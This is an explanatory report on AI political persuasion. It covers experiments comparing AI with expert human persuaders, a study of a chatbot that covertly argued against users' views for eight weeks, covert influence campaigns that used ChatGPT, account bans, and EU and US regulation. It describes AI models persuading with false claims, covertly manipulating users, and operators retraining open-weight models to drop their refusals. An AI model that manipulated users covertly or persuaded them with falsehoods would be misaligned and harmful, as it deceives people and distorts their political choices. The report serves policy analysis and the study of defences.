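*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. In its first three experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. In the first, conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The debaters among the human persuaders had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics and prepared in advance for cash prizes.

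| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control group, in points | How much further AI moved people, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. False claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones, and people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

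In a fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and professional fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again 5 to 10 months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In earlier election experiments, about half the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States (Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025)). A campaign that relied on such conversations would therefore want to hold them shortly before the vote.

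Political advertising may be a fairer comparison than a champion debater, since it is what campaigns mostly buy. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

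#### Eight weeks of hidden argument

All of these participants had agreed to a conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion hidden in everyday chatbot use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject arose naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

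Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy, though the ratio on the underlying scale is closer to 11 to 1. People probably don't discuss any one economic policy with a chatbot often, so there were few chances to make the covert arguments.

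#### What this means for a real campaign

An open campaign has to find people willing to talk. Suppose its chatbot invites 100,000 voters to discuss a policy and 2 per cent stay for a full conversation. If the 21-point effect holds for those 2,000 people, the campaign persuades 420 of them. If the effect then fades as much as it did in Hackenburg's study, about 60 remain persuaded some months later. That could be worth paying for in a close local race, but it wouldn't transform a national election.

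The covert experiment's result is reassuring about fake accounts, which usually get seconds of a stranger's attention, but less reassuring about chatbot owners. A 1-point shift among 10 million users would be 100,000 people, and the owner wouldn't have to recruit them. That figure is probably too high for an owner who pushes everyone in one direction, because many users would already agree, whereas the experimental chatbot argued against whatever each person believed. But a single experiment on one economic policy can't establish how much an owner could influence users over several years and across many subjects.

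In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that there is no evidence that AI's success at persuasion in the laboratory carries over into the real world. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) also says real influence may be harder to achieve. The operations that suppliers have exposed fit this view. The lack of evidence supports it only moderately, because a successful covert operation would try to stay hidden and campaigns rarely publish what they learn about their own methods.

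### What account bans achieve

A company can ban accounts quickly and without going to court. Bans also produce evidence that other companies can use, and the investigation of the fake Dr Godsin began with a lead from Meta. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts in Russia that were promoting the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts based in Israel (OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026)).

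In the Takaichi case, the social media platforms had more effect on the operation than the model's supplier did. According to the user's own report, the platforms removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. When ChatGPT refused to help, the planners went elsewhere.

They could switch to open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. An operator who runs one on a private computer has no account to ban, and the developer never sees the prompts. The developer can't recall the copy or add a filter to it, and a competent engineer can retrain it to stop refusing requests. The Chinese police user claimed that teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, both open-weight. GoLaxy also uses DeepSeek, according to SC Media.

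Safeguards make a difference where operators can't remove them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model. Models could strengthen people's belief in the theory as well as weaken it. Instructing a model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies, though an operator with a private copy would leave that instruction out. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote conspiracies.

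Governments can also pay for computers and hundreds of staff, and their own police won't arrest the people doing the work. In 2023 American prosecutors charged 34 Chinese police officers over a campaign to harass dissidents abroad, but the officers were in China. Even so, the people behind the data-centre posts used ChatGPT through software that hid their location, and OpenAI couldn't say why they preferred it to a Chinese model. Bans will continue to catch operators who use a service like ChatGPT because it is convenient, even when another model would keep their work more secret.

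### European rules on advertising and labels

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 2025. Political advertisements must carry a label and show who paid for them. Advertisers need people's explicit consent to target them online using personal data, and sponsors from outside the EU may not advertise in the three months before a vote. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU rather than comply, so honest campaigns also lost a way to reach voters.

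These rules mostly affect operators who need to buy something. The Chinese contractor's plans for Facebook included paid advertising, which leaves a record of who paid, but free posts from fake accounts leave no such record. A European regulator also can't realistically fine a police department in China.

The EU's AI Act has required labels on some AI content since August 2026. People must be told when they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A European newspaper that reviewed one of Dr Godsin's articles could therefore print it without a label.

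A label that says "AI" may also leave out what people need to know. Participants in the 2025 election experiments knew in advance that they would be talking to an AI, and many changed their minds anyway. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade makes it less persuasive, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief warning helps. Requiring chatbots to disclose who wants to persuade the user, and of what, would probably protect people better than an "AI" label. Covert operators would ignore either rule, so the disclosure requirement would mainly improve the behaviour of lawful campaigns.

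### American deepfake laws and free speech

More than two dozen US states have laws on political deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, audio or video of candidates. Some ban deceptive ones close to an election, and others require a disclaimer. Such laws are hard to defend under the First Amendment, which protects most political speech, including much that is false.

California passed two of the strictest laws against deceptive election content in 2024, after the satirist Christopher Kohls published a parody advertisement with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. One made large platforms remove or label such content, and the other let people sue those who distributed it. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down both, holding that the first conflicted with a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and that the second violated the First Amendment.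 States can still punish narrower wrongs, such as defamation or lying to voters about the date of an election.

Kohls also challenged a Minnesota law, but in January 2025 a judge there refused his request to suspend it, partly because no reasonable person would mistake his parodies for real recordings. The two states' laws differed, so the rulings don't directly conflict, but they suggest that a law is more likely to survive a challenge if it doesn't cover satire.

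Even a deepfake law that survived every legal challenge would not cover most of the operations described above, because they mainly published ordinary text under the names of invented people. Publishing a misleading comment about electricity prices is legal in most circumstances.

A chatbot's owner is even harder to restrain by law. An American court would probably protect an owner who openly made a chatbot favour one party, much as it protects a newspaper's editor, although judges haven't settled how far a chatbot's output counts as speech. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. The act covers X, where Grok posts its answers, but sets no standard for how politically neutral a chatbot has to be.
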